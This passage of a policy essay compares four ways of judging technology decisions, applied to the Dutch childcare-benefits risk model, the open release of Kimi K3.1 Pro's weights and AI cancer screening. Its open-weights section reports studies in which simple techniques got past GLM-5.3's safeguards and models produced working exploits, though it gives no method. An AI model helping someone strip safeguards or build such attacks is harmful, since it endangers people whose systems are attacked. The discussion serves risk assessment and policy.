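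The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, or at least €1.2 billion in total. Many had fallen deep into debt, and some had lost their jobs or homes. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a €2.75 million fine. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020) that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

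An analyst using a longtermist calculation in 2013 would almost certainly not have flagged the model, because there was no plausible way to connect childcare benefits to extinction or any other permanent catastrophe. The best argument for flagging it was that injustice weakens trust in government, which makes later dangers harder to handle. But unpunished fraud also weakens trust, so the same argument could have supported a harsher system. The answer depends on which effect is larger over the very long run, which the analyst could not have known.

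The rights-based assessment would have flagged it most clearly. The model treated people as more suspicious because of their nationality, which was enough to reject it, however much fraud it found. The repayment rule also fails when a family's complaint is compared with that of any one taxpayer. If a family that owed €500 had to repay €20,000, the extra money was worth about a fifth of a cent to each of ten million taxpayers. An assessment of the software alone could have missed the repayment problem, because the worst harm came from what officials did after the model had selected a family.

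The forecast-free rule would also have rejected the system, because the model could plausibly select innocent families and a refund years later could not undo an eviction. Officials could have made the system easier to correct by checking a random sample of applications alongside the high-scoring ones, to see whether the high scores were justified. For the same reason, they could have waited to recover any money until parents had been able to appeal.

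Cost-benefit analysis would have given the right answer only if the analyst had counted the harm to parents. Demanding €20,000 from a family is a transfer in a proper cost-benefit analysis, because the family loses as much as the treasury gains, and the debt then causes further harm. The analyst would also have needed to know how many families the authority would wrongly pursue. The rights-based and forecast-free approaches needed only facts available at the start, namely that the model used nationality and that a small mistake could cost a family everything it had received.

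### Publishing the weights of a capable model

Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers in late October 2026. Kimi, the company's AI service, promised the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot could have changed its mind before publishing the weights, but once they were out, anyone could remove the safeguards and Moonshot could not recall the model, just as OpenAI could not recall GPT-2.

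Openly available models are only a little less capable than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because 29 more days had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out unreleased closed models, so the true gap may be larger.

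The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October, before K3.1 Pro's weights were public, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading among open-weight models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

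Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a test of marginal risk, the extra risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The test has six steps, shown here for the danger that criminals use an open model to break into computer systems:

1. **Identify the threat.** The developer specifies who would attack, what they would attack and how the model would help, such as a criminal with little training using it to break into a hospital's network.
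2. **Assess the existing risk.** It estimates what the same criminal could do without the model, using search engines, ordinary hacking tools and other AI systems.
3. **Assess existing defences.** These include software updates, network monitoring and the police.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The developer compares the attacks that are possible with the model to those in step 2, after allowing for the defences in step 3.
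5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders may be able to use the same model to find and repair flaws first.
6. **State uncertainties and assumptions.** Other people can then see which of them the conclusion depends on.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier research on several kinds of misuse and found that most of it lacked enough evidence to judge the marginal risk. The test improves on listing bad things a model could do, since criminals can already do many of them without the model.

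The evidence for step 4 is now stronger. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but other research also suggests that the model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. This also matters for step 5, because defenders would need to deliver updates faster.

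The result depends heavily on the comparison in step 2. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot argued that its model was less capable than closed models already available to the public, and that open access would help defenders. K3.1 Pro added no new abilities beyond those of the closed models, but criminals cannot freely use a closed model whose safeguards work. The marginal risk was therefore larger when measured against what criminals could already run without safeguards.

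Neither comparison prevents small steps from adding up to a large one. Suppose AI-assisted attacks cause $1 billion of damage a year, and the test permits any release that raises the damage by no more than 5%. Developers release one model a month, compare each model with the previous one, and raise the damage by exactly 5% each time. After a year the damage is $1.8 billion, and after four years it is more than $10 billion, although every release passed the test.

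Comparing open models with closed ones has a similar effect. A rule that lets developers publish any model three months behind the best closed one would eventually let them publish a model of any capability, three months late. For example, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations in June. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen.

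Measuring risk from a fixed starting point would solve part of the problem. In the example, a regulator that allowed a total increase of 50% over the original damage would permit eight releases and refuse the ninth. The ninth developer could fairly complain that its model added no more risk than each of the others. Refusing it would also achieve little if a company in another country published a similar model soon afterwards. The limit therefore has to apply to many developers, and the regulator should adjust it when defences improve.

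In a cost-benefit analysis, suppose that six months of open access would save 500 lives through uses that closed models do not serve. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the weights would enable attacks that kill 10,000 people, and that six months of testing would reveal this danger. Publishing now would save 500 lives but cause 1,000 deaths in expectation, so the developer should wait. If the chance were below 5%, it should publish. The decision depends on the probability of a major attack and on the assumption that testing would detect the danger.

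Developers often argue that a rival will publish a similar model anyway. If there is a 90% chance that a rival does so immediately, waiting prevents only 100 expected deaths, but it also leads to only 50, because people can use the rival's model. Waiting is still better, though the decision matters less. The developer's commercial gain from publishing first may not shrink in the same way, which is a reason to be careful with this argument when a developer makes it.

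Under the forecast-free rule, the company should offer access through its own servers, let outsiders test the model, and decide about the weights later, because publishing them is irreversible. Moonshot followed this order, but it released the weights less than two weeks after opening access. AISI published its results on 8 December, more than a month after the weights were released and too late to affect the decision.

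A rights-based assessment depends on whether the people harmed could get a remedy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block an abuser and help identify the source of an attack, but it can do neither after publishing the weights. Losing these abilities is a strong reason not to publish a model that would expose identifiable people to serious harm, such as an image generator that makes fake sexual pictures of real women. It is less decisive when the risk is small and spread over everyone, because each person's complaint is weak.

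For a longtermist, the decision depends on whether the dangers of open release, such as misuse and loss of control, outweigh the danger of a few companies holding all the power. Because open release cannot be undone, there is a modest reason to wait, since a few months' benefits are tiny compared with a long future. But a longtermist who thinks concentrated power is the greater danger could reasonably prefer open release.

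### The twelve verdicts

Each cell gives the verdict, followed by the input that decides it.

| Approach | AI in breast-cancer screening | Dutch risk model | Publishing a capable model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist expected value | Adopt if unknown long-run effects cancel; otherwise no verdict. *Direction of the effect on extinction risk* | No warning. *Long-run effect on trust in government* | Wait, but only weakly. *Whether openness raises or lowers existential risk* |
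| Forecast-free rule | Adopt in stages. *Whether the hospital can return to two radiologists* | Reject. *Whether families can recover from a mistake* | Offer access on company servers first. *Irreversibility* |
| Rights-based assessment | Adopt. *Whether any group of women does worse* | Reject. *Use of nationality* | Withhold if identifiable people face serious harm. *Whether victims can get a remedy* |
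| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Adopt. *Value of earlier detection and radiologists' time* | Reject if the analysis includes harm to parents. *Number of families wrongly pursued, and the harm to each* | Wait if a major attack is likely enough. *Its probability, 5% in the example* |

The approaches agree most about screening, because a large trial measured the main effects, the benefits go to the women who bear the risks, and a hospital can reverse its decision. They would disagree if the software found more cancers overall but fewer among women with dense breasts. Cost-benefit analysis might still favour the software, while a rights-based assessment would require the hospital to have a second reader check those women's scans.

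In the Dutch case, the system fails under three approaches, but for different reasons, so the verdicts could differ if the facts changed. Suppose the authority had fixed the repayment rule, and including nationality helped officials find 1,000 incorrect claims in every 10,000 checks instead of 950. Using nationality could then pass a cost-benefit analysis if the harm to the people it singled out seemed small. It might also pass the forecast-free rule, because mistakes would no longer ruin anyone. It would clearly still fail only the rights-based assessment.

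Each approach allows for caution about releasing open weights, but they require very different amounts of evidence. In the cost-benefit example, the developer must judge whether the chance of a major attack is above 5%, which it can investigate by testing the model and studying how criminals use similar ones. Using Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, a longtermist would have to judge whether waiting lowers existential risk by more than one in 200 billion, which no test could establish.
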